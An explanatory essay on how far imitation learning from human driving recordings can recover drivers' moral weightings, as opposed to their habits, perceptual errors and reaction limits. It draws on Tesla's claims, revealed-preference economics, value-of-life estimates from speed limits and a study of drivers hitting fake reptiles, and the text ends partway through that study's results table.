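# What Imitation Learning Recovers from Human Behaviour: Moral Weightings, Habits, Skill Limits and Errors

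## The question: what does a machine learn from watching drivers?

Imitation learning trains a machine on recordings of what people do, without anyone writing down its goal. Engineers use it for robots, virtual characters and self-driving cars. The people recorded act partly on what they care about, but they also follow habits, overlook things, misjudge distances and react late. The recordings mix all of this together, so how much of people's values a machine can recover depends on what its designers assume about the other influences. Driving is a good case for studying this problem because drivers repeatedly decide how much of their own time, comfort and safety to give up for a pedestrian, cyclist, dog or turtle in the road.

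Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, confidently answered this question in October 2025, in a workshop talk at the International Conference on Computer Vision and in a post on X summarizing the talk. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," he wrote in the post, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He claimed that by training on human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what ..."

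The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the thought experiment now called the trolley problem in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* (2024) describes a version for automated cars, in which a car is about to crash and can swerve towards one person or towards five. A common reply is that a real car will hardly ever face such a choice. In a post that Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) translates in full, Elluswamy argues that although the dramatic case may be rare, small trade-offs of the same kind come up all the time.

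### The puddle, the chickens and the geese

The main example is a Tesla that comes to a large puddle on a two-way road and can either drive through it or enter the oncoming lane to go round it. A programmer could write one rule against driving through puddles and another against entering the oncoming lane, but the rules conflict here, so somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) described this as weighing the "pain" of the puddle against the risk of the other lane. The right choice also depends on how much of the road ahead is visible, because a car may be hidden round a bend even when the lane looks empty. In this case the road was clear for a long way, and the Tesla went round the puddle.

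Even ordinary braking involves a choice of this kind. Braking too early slows the trip, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the best point depends on the car's speed and the situation. Elluswamy said Tesla used to write such preferences into code but could not do it well. It replaced the hand-written planner with a single neural network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Engineers call such a system end-to-end.

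The other two examples involve birds. In one clip, chickens cross the road and the car waits for them all, including a last straggler. Elluswamy pointed out that there was no risk of a collision by then, and that waiting "was just the right thing to do." In the other clip, geese stand in the car's way and show no sign of moving, and the car reverses and goes round them. Elluswamy's February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, adds that the cue is how the birds' legs move, and that nobody would want to write a "chicken leg detector" by hand.

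These examples support the claim about values to different degrees. Distinguishing chickens that are about to cross from geese that will stay put is prediction, and a driver who didn't care about birds, or even wanted to hit them, could do it just as well. Waiting for the last chicken comes closer to a value, because the car behaves as if it were giving up a few seconds for the bird's sake. The puddle example also involves a moral trade-off, because much of the risk falls on a stranger coming the other way.

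King of Computer Media's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) pairs the three examples with clips that Tesla owners posted in February, March and September 2024. The clips show Tesla's software driving, but not what human drivers did in front of the same puddle or the same chickens, so nobody can use them to check whether the car is as patient as the people it learned from, or more so. In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, the blogger qwagrox also suggests that the network in the puddle example may only have linked large dark reflective patches with turning the wheel, in which case a sheet of black plastic would set off the same manoeuvre. Elluswamy conceded the general danger in the February talk, where he named spurious correlations as one of the hard problems of the method. Tesla tries to address it with a great deal of carefully selected data.

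### Terms

A *demonstrator* is a person whose recorded behaviour trains the machine. Tesla's demonstrators are the owners who drive its cars. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. Tesla's network is a policy, as is the much simpler rule "brake for anything larger than a cat".

A *reward function* is a numerical score for situations and actions that represents what an agent is trying to achieve. It might give a driver one point for each kilometre covered, and subtract ten for a hard stop and a million for hitting a child. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a search for the policy with the highest expected total of these scores over time. A *moral weighting* is the part of the score that concerns other parties. It is how much the agent counts harm to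 one of them against harm to another, or against its own time, comfort and safety.

People can teach a machine by scoring what it does or by showing it what to do. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes reinforcement learning, which uses the scores, from imitation learning, which uses the gap between the machine's behaviour and the demonstration. Imitation learning has two main forms.

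*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to predict a demonstrator's action from the situation, without estimating why the demonstrator took it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers, from a driver's actions, a reward function that the driver seems to pursue. The machine can then search for the policy that scores best on that function, and this policy may differ from anything in the recordings.

### One turtle, seven explanations

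Suppose a car is travelling at 80 kilometres an hour on a country road, and a turtle is partway across the lane. The car does not slow down. The recording contains video of the road, a steady speed and a straight steering wheel. At least seven things could have been going on in the driver's head.

| What lay behind it | What it implies about the driver's concern for turtles | What a car with better eyes and faster reactions would do on that driver's behalf |
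|---|---|---|
| Low concern for turtles | Low | Drive on |
| The driver did not see it | Nothing | Slow down, if the driver cares about turtles |
| The driver took it for debris | Nothing | Slow down for a turtle, drive over cardboard |
| Fear that the car behind would run into the back | Lower than the concern for people's necks, perhaps still high | Check the gap behind, then slow early and gently if there is room |
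| Habit of never braking for small things | Little, since the driver did not weigh the matter | Unclear until the driver does weigh it |
| Slow reaction | Probably some, since the driver was trying to brake | Stop in time |
| A deliberate hit | Below zero | Aim for the turtle, which no designer would allow |

The third column varies a great deal, although the behaviour that produced it hardly varies. Tesla's network has to output roughly two numbers for each moment, the next steering and acceleration values. In most rows of the table, the driver's two numbers are the same because the driver continues straight on at a constant speed.

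A little algebra shows why. Let $w$ be the weight that a driver gives to the turtle's life, measured in seconds of the driver's own time. Let $q$ be the probability, in the driver's mind, that the thing ahead is a live turtle. Let $d$ be the amount by which braking now would cut the chance of hitting it, and $c$ the cost of braking, in lost time and in danger from behind. A driver who thinks about it will brake when

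$$w \times q \times d > c.$$

An observer who sees that a car did not brake can infer, at most, that the left side was no larger than the right. There are several possible reasons. A driver who cares little about the turtle has a small $w$, and one who wants to hit it has a negative $w$. A driver who doesn't see the turtle, or mistakes it for cardboard, has a $q$ near zero. A slow reaction shrinks $d$, and a truck close behind raises $c$. A driver acting from habit doesn't compare the two sides at all.

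Suppose two drivers each consider braking as bad as losing 5 seconds, and braking would cut the chance of a hit by 0.9. The first would give up 100 seconds to save a turtle but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the lump ahead is alive, so the left side is 0.9 and the driver carries on. The second is certain that it is a turtle but would give up only 4 seconds to save it, so the left side is 3.6 and this driver carries on too. Their recordings match, although the first driver values the turtle twenty-five times as highly as the second. If the lump is a turtle, a machine that can always tell turtles from mud should brake if it has the first driver's weighting, which makes the left side 90, and carry on if it has the second's, which leaves it at 3.6.

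Reaction time works the same way. At 80 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 22 metres a second. If the turtle comes into view 45 metres ahead and the driver needs two seconds to recognise it and reach the brake, the car travels 44 of those metres before it begins to slow. A machine that responds in a fifth of a second and brakes hard on a dry road would stop in about 40 metres. A machine that copies the driver's speed on the approach to the turtle copies a limit of the human nervous system that the driver would have been glad to be rid of.

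Some of the seven do leave traces. A deliberate hit often involves a swerve towards the animal, unless it was already in the path of the tyres. If a driver reacts too slowly, the brake lights may come on just past the turtle. The truck behind appears on the rear cameras, so a model could in principle connect it with the decision not to brake. Comparing many drivers can also help. If people slow for turtles at noon but not at dusk, poor sight is a better explanation than indifference. Adding more recordings from the same conditions helps much less. A thousand recordings of the same stretch of road in the same light would give a good estimate of the share of drivers who do not slow, but even if that share were nine in ten, the recordings would not show whether those drivers did not care or did not notice the turtle.

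Tesla's cars have "better eyes" in that they watch in every direction at once and do not get tired, but their cameras need light and contrast. In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained why the company's robotaxis in Austin still stopped running at 11 p.m. He said the main remaining problem was "to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). If a robotaxi ran over such a kitten, an observer would face the turtle problem again, because the video would not show whether the software gave kittens too little weight or failed to detect this one.

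### Behaviour, preference and considered preference

A machine that watches drivers could be built to learn any of three things, and the claim that cars pick up human values means something different in each case.

One thing a machine can learn is what drivers do in a given situation and how often they do it. If nine drivers in ten pass a turtle without slowing, a faithful copy will do the same nine times in ten, whatever the drivers' reasons were. For some purposes this is the right target. A self-driving car that has to predict what the human driver in the next lane will do must account for that driver's lapses as well as their intentions.

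Another is the preference behind the behaviour, the $w$ in the inequality. To recover it, the learner has to subtract the effects of poor sight, false beliefs and slow reactions, so it needs some estimate of how often each affects drivers. Economists have argued for decades over how far choices alone can show what people want. In AI research, *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious form of the project, in which a machine would learn an explicit utility function (a numerical score of how good things are, like a reward function) from human behaviour and then maximise it. The essay also notes that small errors in such a function can lead to bad results. A machine that mistook a driver's inattention for indifference would make this kind of error and then act on it.

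The last, called the *normative preference* here, is the preference the driver would endorse on reflection if informed, attentive and free of error. It can differ from the preference the driver had in the car. Someone who saw the turtle, was late for work and drove on may think that evening that stopping would have been worth half a minute, while someone else may think it over and stand by the choice. Recordings of driving provide the least evidence about this target, because drivers reflect after the drive, if at all.

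For the puddle, the three are probably similar. Most drivers see a large puddle in good time, recognise it and have a fair idea of what driving through it would do, so their behaviour is a decent guide to what they want. It is a much worse guide when they meet a small animal while driving at speed, because they may have only a second or two, a poor view and no settled opinion.

Elluswamy has described more than one target for the network. In the February talk he said the correct action to learn was the one that "the human took or whatever optimized the reward", and those can be different actions. In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, in June 2026, he said that human drivers at the dangerous end "do horrible things for no good reason, maybe for fun", and that the software is safer partly because a computer is never distracted and does not argue with its spouse.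 So the car is meant to learn drivers' patience with chickens but not their distraction or cruelty. Distraction is an error, and removing it brings the car closer to what drivers want. Dangerous driving for fun is harder to classify because some people want to drive that way, so a company that leaves it out of the car is making its own choice about which human values to keep.

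## Revealed and stated preferences in economics

Economists were inferring what people want from what they do long before imitation learning existed. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed doing this from purchases alone. Earlier theorists had instead started from utility, a quantity of satisfaction that people supposedly maximise, and derived people's choices from it. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a preference in Samuelson's approach is only a formal description of how someone chooses, and the test is whether the person's choices are consistent with each other.

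Economists call a preference inferred from people's observed choices a revealed preference. They can also ask people what they would choose or approve, which gives a stated preference. Researchers can collect both kinds of evidence from drivers, and economists know a good deal about how each can mislead.

### Samuelson's consistency test

The test compares two bundles of goods. A shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B is also affordable must never buy B when A is affordable. Economists now call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference.

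Suppose two shoppers each have $20 a week for fruit. In the first week an apple costs $1 and an orange $2. In the second week the prices swap.

| Shopper | Bought in week 1 | Bought in week 2 | What the other week's fruit would have cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 apples, 5 oranges | 5 apples, 10 oranges | $25 in both weeks | Passes |
| Ben | 4 apples, 8 oranges | 8 apples, 4 oranges | $16 in both weeks | Fails |

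Ann buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper. She could not afford either week's bundle in the other week, so her purchases do not conflict. In week 1 Ben bought 4 apples and 8 oranges, although 8 apples and 4 oranges would have cost him $4 less. In week 2 he bought 8 apples and 4 oranges, although 4 apples and 8 oranges would have cost him $4 less. No fixed ranking of the two bundles fits both of his purchases.

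In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to longer chains of choices, so that it also excludes picking A over B, B over C and C over A. A shopper who satisfies the extended rule behaves as if maximising some utility function, and an economist can use that function to predict purchases at new prices.

A driver who never slows for turtles also behaves consistently, whether the cause is indifference or poor eyesight. A utility function that gives turtles no weight fits the behaviour in either case.

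Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a preference is only a pattern in people's choices or a real state of mind. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view behaviourism and the second mentalism. They write that behaviourism went out of fashion in psychology long ago but remains the orthodoxy in economics. An engineer who only wants to clone drivers' behaviour can be a behaviourist. Someone who claims that a car has learned drivers' values needs the mentalist view, because the seven drivers who pass the turtle behave alike but care about different things.

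### Sen on choosing without preferring

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has criticised inferring preferences from choices since the 1970s. One of his objections is that people often choose without having a preference. In an old story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If it ate from one anyway, an observer would infer a preference that it doesn't have. Similarly, drivers who meet an animal they have never thought about still have to pass it somehow, and the camera records a trade-off between its life and their time even if they had no view on the matter. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, argues that part of Sen's criticism doesn't apply to newer versions of revealed preference theory, but that incomplete preferences of this kind are still a problem for them.

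Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" distinguishes sympathy from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of other people being tortured. Someone who feels sick knowing about the torture and acts to stop it acts from sympathy, because their own welfare is at stake. Someone who feels no worse off, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, acts from commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose an outcome that leaves them worse off, and an economist who infers their welfare from that choice will get it wrong.

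In another of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which he would have taken, and when he says the small one, of course, the second points out that this is the one he has. Sen thinks the complaint makes sense if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of commitment while still wanting the large one. Peacock describes the first boy as following a norm, and reports that the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubts whether the example shows commitment. On either reading, the first boy would have chosen the apple he wanted less.

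Social rules can also make sensible people fail Samuelson's test. Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but will not take the last one. The guest takes nothing if the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. Adding a second apple should not change how the guest ranks the first apple against nothing, but it does change which choice is polite. An economist could repair the theory by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but would then need to know about manners before deciding which choices to compare.

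At a merge, each driver would save a few seconds by never letting anyone in, but everyone gets through faster if each driver lets one car in. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, describes Sen's view that in such cases people who cooperate by following a moral rule do better, even by their own true preferences, than people who each act on those preferences directly. A recording of the merge shows drivers giving up time for strangers. A machine that copies the rule of letting one car in will merge well, but one that infers that drivers value a stranger's time as highly as their own may let in five cars at once.

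### Choices and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists cannot infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. Since she is alive, an observer who looks only at the options he actually had would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommends abandoning it. He accepts that economists should want testable theories but denies that this requires them to leave out unobservable states of mind.

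In the turtle inequality, $q$ is the probability the driver assigns to the lump ahead being a live turtle. Two of the seven explanations for not slowing, that the driver didn't see the turtle or mistook it for debris, are cases of Romeo's problem. An analyst who assumes that drivers know what is on the road sets $q$ to 1 for everyone and attributes all the remaining variation to how much they care.

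Berneman (2016) argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that Hausman does not go far enough, because choices would fail to reveal preferences even if the chooser's beliefs were known. An example is the driver who wants to spare the turtle but brakes too late.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) reviews recent defences of the view that preferences are just patterns in choices, and argues against them. Besides the argument from belief, it discusses an argument from causality. We ordinarily explain a driver's braking by saying that they wanted to spare the animal, but if that preference is just a pattern in the driver's choices, the pattern includes the braking and so can't have caused it. This argument matters less for imitation, where a policy needs to predict behaviour but not explain it. The argument from belief matters a great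 deal, because a car with better sensors than its demonstrators will act on different beliefs from theirs.

### When people choose against their own interests

Even a well-informed choice can go against what the person wants on reflection. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, name five conditions under which choices are likely to differ from normative preferences.

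The best evidence that choices can diverge from people's interests concerns passive choice. At four American companies, between 25 and 43 per cent of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hiring when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 per cent. Employees' interests cannot have depended that much on how they were enrolled, so many must have kept the default. Choices are also a less reliable guide to interests when options are complex, since people avoid options that are hard to assess and misjudge the ones they take. Limited experience causes similar problems. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and the difference shrinks as they learn. Marketing can also persuade investors to pay far more for one index fund than for another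 that does the same job.

The last condition is delay between costs and benefits. Suppose an effort costs 4 units today and brings a benefit of 6 tomorrow, and a person counts anything later than today at half its value. When planning well ahead, the person halves both, gets $-2 + 3 = 1$, and intends to make the effort. When the day comes, the cost counts in full, the sum is $-4 + 3 = -1$, and the person puts it off. The same person has two revealed preferences, and we cannot tell from the choices alone which one deserves respect.

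Several of these conditions hold when a driver approaches a small animal at speed. Carrying on is the default because it takes no action. The driver has a second or two to compare braking hard with swerving. Feedback is also poor, because someone who runs over a turtle may mistake the bump for a stone and never learn to look more carefully. A driver waiting for chickens gives much better evidence of values, because the car is already stopped, the birds are in plain view, and the driver has to decide when to move off.

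Beshears and colleagues also propose six ways to get closer to normative preferences. Researchers can estimate a model that contains both preferences and errors, such as the simple logit choice model used in inverse reinforcement learning. They can look at choices people make when no default is available, give extra weight to experienced people or to well-informed people, average over many people, or ask people what they prefer. None of these methods works everywhere. Averaging removes errors only if their mean is near zero. Failing to notice turtles can only make drivers brake for them less often, so averaging over drivers would not remove that error.

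### Inferring the mistake along with the preference

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin offer a more exact way to separate the two. They start with a situation in which everyone's preference is obvious, use it to find out what a person believes, and carry that belief over to a situation in which the preference is unclear.

Their example is a person who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, this person turns down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and takes one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. With a fair coin, the second bet pays less on average, $102.50 against $105. With no earlier flips, the same person picks the first bet. Since nobody's liking for money depends on how a coin lands, the choice must reflect a belief that tails is due. If the person cares only about the average payout, they must put the chance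 of heads below $30/65$, or about 46 per cent.

In the next choice, after three heads, the person prefers a bet that pays 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails to one that pays 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. Taking less fruit would be hard to explain without the earlier bets, which show that this person expects tails. Since they chose the bet that pays oranges on tails, they must like oranges more than apples, and they are giving up fruit because of a false belief about coins. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that behaviour can reveal preferences that it fails to satisfy.

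The method would work for drivers if researchers could find an object that every driver wants to avoid. A loose brick is about the size of a turtle and can damage a tyre. If drivers at dusk hit bricks as often as they hit turtles, poor sight probably explains most of the turtle collisions, but it doesn't if they steer round the bricks and still hit the turtles. The comparison assumes that bricks and turtles are equally easy to see, which researchers couldn't learn from the drivers' choices alone.

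Kőszegi and Rabin think that some such assumption is always necessary, even for perfectly rational people. A person who always shares when given the chance might enjoy sharing, or might share only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody had asked. The person shares in both cases, so an observer could not tell from any number of these choices whether the person benefited from having the opportunity.

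### Welfare without a theory of error

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid deciding what counts as an error by treating choices themselves as a guide to welfare, whatever their cause. They say a person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Where choices conflict, they leave the comparison open.

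If a person picks $a$ from $a$ and $b$, $b$ from $b$ and $c$, and $c$ from $a$ and $c$, the choices form a cycle and fail the extended version of Samuelson's test. If the person also picks $a$ when all three are on offer, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion still ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, because the person never takes the lower-ranked option when the higher-ranked one is available. It does not rank $a$ against $c$, since the person has taken each with the other available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never produces a cycle, provided the data include a choice from every finite set of options. It also never ranks another available option above one the person chose in a situation that counts.

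Bernheim and Rangel's welfare criterion often gives no answer. If a driver brakes for turtles at noon and drives past them at dusk, neither action is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the light as an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that affects the choice but shouldn't affect an outsider's judgement of what is good for the chooser. They allow an analyst to discard choices made under bad conditions, so someone who threw out the dusk recordings would get a clear preference for braking. But that analyst needs a reason to discard dusk rather than noon. The obvious reason, that people see badly at dusk, is a theory of error.

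Critics of all these methods object that outsiders who label other people's choices as mistakes impose their own values. Bernheim and Rangel share this worry. They argue that economists who separate a person's "true" utility from the utility implied by their choices must either make paternalistic judgements or find some other measure of well-being, and Bernheim argues elsewhere that direct measures have serious conceptual problems of their own. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and Mistakes*, show that economists can often explain an apparent mistake as a sensible response to the effort of deciding. That effort may be a real burden on the person or only a device to make the model fit. For example, a habit of never braking for small things might be carelessness, or it might be a reasonable way for a tired driver to save attention for children and lorries.

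Kőszegi and Rabin answer that treating every choice as correct is also an assumption about human nature, and no more modest than the alternative. They are right, but the critics' objection is stronger against some labels than others. Saying that a driver mistook a turtle for cardboard is a factual claim that requires no view about how much turtles matter, whereas saying that a driver who recognised the turtle gave it too little weight does require one. Many cases fall in between, such as the driver who regrets later that evening that they were in a hurry. In such cases, Beshears and colleagues would have outsiders give advice only when several different measures of the person's interests agree.

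### Asking people

People who are asked about a turtle know that there is a turtle, so their answers aren't affected by poor light, slow reactions or mistaken identity, as recorded behaviour can be. Questions can also cover situations that a person will never face. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) gives the example of what someone would do as emperor of Rome.

Economists have mostly distrusted stated preferences because nothing depends on the answers. Ashenfelter (2006), in *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life*, describes this as the main objection to asking people how much they would pay for safety, since they might decide differently if the risk and the money were real. The resulting error is called hypothetical bias. In a 2005 review of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues found that the median hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the real one, and some people overstated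 by far more. Stated plans have the same problem. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey thought they were saving too little. A third of those employees planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

People also shape their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Saying that one would brake for a turtle takes no effort and makes a kind impression, and surveys that ask whom a self-driving car should spare invite similar answers. Beshears and colleagues point out that actions can be biased in the same way, because people also act to impress others, as when a driver waits for the last chicken to cross because there are children in the back seat.

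The most damaging finding for anyone who wants a moral weighting, though, is that survey answers can be insensitive to the number of lives at stake. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in waste-oil ponds.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
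| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

The number of birds rose a hundredfold but the offers rose by only a tenth, so the implied value of one bird was about 90 times as high in the first group as in the last. One explanation, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman favoured, is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and put a price on the feeling it gives them. If so, the survey measures how much they dislike the picture, and we can learn little from it about how they would trade birds against money.

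Researchers who run such surveys have several replies. The bird survey also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so respondents could reasonably have seen them as roughly the same small problem. Exxon, which was facing claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the research. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson listed some thirty other studies in which people offered to pay more when they would get more. In 1993 a panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, concluded that careful surveys could give estimates reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court. It recommended asking people to vote on a specific programme at a specific price. Later researchers reduced hypothetical bias by warning respondents about it in advance, or by telling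 them that the results would influence a real decision.

These replies defend the method better than they defend the bird numbers. If people responded to the percentages, their answers still depended on how the researchers described the birds, and a designer who wanted the value of one animal would have to decide which description to trust. Beshears and colleagues take a middle position that seems right for drivers too. They would not take statements at face value, but they find it strange to infer what someone truly wants without considering what that person says about it.

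### What speed limits reveal about the value of a life

The best-known attempt to infer a moral trade-off from driving concerns speed limits. In 1974 the United States imposed a national limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and 40 of the 47 states with such roads did so. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) used this change to estimate how much saved travel time these states were willing to accept in exchange for one additional death.

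Simply comparing fast roads with slow ones would not have worked. Drivers speed up on safe roads and slow down on dangerous ones, so across all roads speed and deaths appear almost unrelated. The companion paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, shows how the new law got round this. The authors compared 21 states that raised the limit with 7 that kept the old one, and rural interstates with similar roads on which the limit could not change. The higher limit raised speeds by about 4 per cent, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35 per cent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. The average wage in the states that adopted the limit was $12.33 an hour in 1997 dollars, so the time was worth

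$$125{,}000 \times \$12.33 \approx \$1.54 \text{ million}$$

per death, with a sampling error of about a third.

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money people would accept for a small extra risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The $1.54 million is an upper bound on it. A state raises its speed limit when $V$, the value of the time saved per extra death, exceeds $V^*$, the smallest amount the state would accept. Accepting $1.54 million therefore shows only that a state's $V^*$ was lower than that. One state might have needed $1.5 million and another $200,000, and both would have raised their limits. By the same reasoning, states that refused would supply a lower bound, but nobody observed how many hours they would have saved or how many deaths they would have added.

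All of this assumes the states knew how many people would die. Suppose drivers in a state saved 12.5 million hours and 100 more people died. If the lawmakers had expected only 50 deaths, they believed they were accepting one death for every 250,000 hours saved.

| Deaths the state expected | Hours saved per expected death | Upper bound on the value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the true number | 125,000 | $1.54 million |
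| 50 | 250,000 | $3.08 million |
| 200 | 62,500 | $0.77 million |

The law, the signs, the speeds and the deaths are the same in every row. A state that valued a life at $2.5 million would have raised its speed limit if it expected 50 deaths, but kept the old one if it had known the true number. A machine that learned from the decision to raise the limit, and assumed the state's beliefs were accurate, would give human life too little weight. Ashenfelter makes the more general point that choices based on mistaken beliefs still reveal the trade-off if the analyst knows what people believed, but finding that out "may be very difficult".

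Ashenfelter and Greenstone think that the states were well informed. The National Research Council had published a widely read report on the effects of the limit in 1984, and no state reversed its decision. That is reasonable evidence that lawmakers had access to good figures, but weaker evidence that they believed them. A few years later, beliefs about how speed affects deaths varied widely. When Congress repealed the national limit altogether in 1995, safety groups predicted 6,400 more deaths, according to *Speed Doesn't Kill*, a Cato Institute paper arguing against the limit. The paper also reports that the death rate fell to a record low in 1997. Neither figure isolates the effect of the repeal, because deaths per mile had been falling for decades, but a lawmaker could easily have believed either side.

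The figure also depends on the statistical method. Ashenfelter reports about $1.6 million when the analysis uses proportional changes in speeds and deaths, and about $6 million when it uses absolute changes. Halving the expected deaths would change the figure by less than this. Quiggin (2004), in *More research on speeding and road deaths*, notes that the estimates from speed limits are lower than most estimates from surveys, risky jobs and medical spending. States may have valued lives less than people do in those other settings, or they may have underestimated the deaths.

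Even a perfect estimate would cover only part of what a self-driving car needs. Ashenfelter chose speed limits partly because the people who save the time are the same people who run the risk, so the figure describes how drivers trade their own time against their own safety. It doesn't cover a driver who passes a turtle or a pedestrian too fast, because that driver saves time while putting most of the risk on someone else.

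### Fuel prices and the value of time

The calculation also depends on what an hour is worth. Wolff (2014), in *Value of time*, estimated this from how fast people drove on eight stretches of flat, uncongested highway in Washington State between 2005 and 2008. Driving faster than 60 miles per hour burns extra fuel, so when fuel prices rise, a driver who keeps the same speed pays more for each minute saved.

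Using hourly data that excluded hours of rain, frost and poor visibility, Wolff found that drivers slowed by 0.27 miles per hour for each extra dollar on a gallon of fuel. Weekly averages had seemed to show the opposite, because people drive faster in summer, when fuel costs more. Over about 71 miles, slowing by that much saves 4.6 cents of fuel and adds 17 seconds of travel time, summed across the people in the car, which implies that they value their time at $10.02 an hour. Driving slower also reduces the chance of a crash and of a speeding ticket. If drivers also slow down for these reasons, the estimate rises by about a quarter, to $12.70. Wolff's estimates range from 45 to 63 per cent of the average wage. Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued time at the full wage, and at Wolff's rates their $1.54 million estimate of the value of a statistical life would fall to between about $0.7 million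 and $1 million.

Earlier studies of what people paid to avoid traffic jams and queues had estimated the value of time at 78 to 93 per cent of the wage, while one survey had estimated it at 14 to 27 per cent. Wolff suspects errors in both kinds of estimate. People who pay to leave a traffic jam are also buying relief from frustration, which makes their time look more valuable than it is. People who answer a survey at home may not remember how frustrating the jam was, and may dislike putting a price on their time at all. The survey answers are too low here, but answers to surveys about good causes tend to be too high, so no single correction would turn statements into preferences.

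Drivers' stated responses to fuel prices also sounded larger than their actual ones. In a 2007 survey that Wolff cites, 73 per cent of drivers said that high prices had made them drive more slowly and accelerate more smoothly. The measured slowdown was too small for most people to notice on a speedometer.

Wolff doubts that many drivers do the arithmetic, and thinks that high prices mainly make them pay more attention to their speed. This matters because the $10 estimate depends mainly on the assumption that drivers had already weighed fuel against time and chosen the speed that suited them. The size of the slowdown hardly affects the estimate, since a slowdown twice as large would save about twice the fuel and add about twice the travel time, leaving the ratio almost the same. A driver who cruised at 71 out of habit, and slowed a little when fuel prices were in the news, would therefore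 seem to value an hour at nearly the same $10.

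## How drivers treat animals on the road

Drivers' responses to speed limits and fuel prices show how they trade time against money and their own safety, but not how they treat animals. To study that, researchers have put fake animals on roads and watched what drivers do. A few drivers deliberately hit the animal, a few stop to rescue it, and most drive past. Deliberate hits are hard to distinguish from accidents, and the researchers have tried several ways of telling them apart.

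### Snakes and turtles in Ontario

The causeway at Long Point, Ontario, separates a large wildlife area from a bay of Lake Erie. Biologists who walked it regularly from 1979 onwards counted more than 32,000 dead animals. MeatEater's *Studies Show 3% of Drivers Swerve to Hit Snakes and Turtles* reports that many of the dead reptiles lay on parts of the road that tyres don't usually touch, which made the biologists suspect that some drivers were aiming at them.

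Ashley, Kosloski and Petrie (2007), in *Incidence of Intentional Vehicle-Reptile Mortality*, tested this with a fake turtle, a fake snake, a disposable cup and a streak of grease. They put each on the centre line, between the painted dashes, where a car staying in its lane wouldn't touch it. Observers hid about 20 metres from the road, at sites where drivers had a clear view ahead. For each object, they counted the first 500 passing vehicles that were more than 250 metres from any other. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Human Dimensions of Wildlife*.

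The grease was there to measure accidents. Drivers would hardly notice it, so anyone who ran over it had presumably just drifted across the line. The cup showed how drivers treat a visible object that isn't alive. Ashley and colleagues give the total number of hits on the two reptiles and the ratios between objects, which imply roughly these counts:

| Object | Hits per 500 vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|
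| Snake | 31 | 6.2% |
| Turtle | 22 | 4.4% |
| Cup | 16 | 3.2% |
| Grease | 13 | 2.6% |

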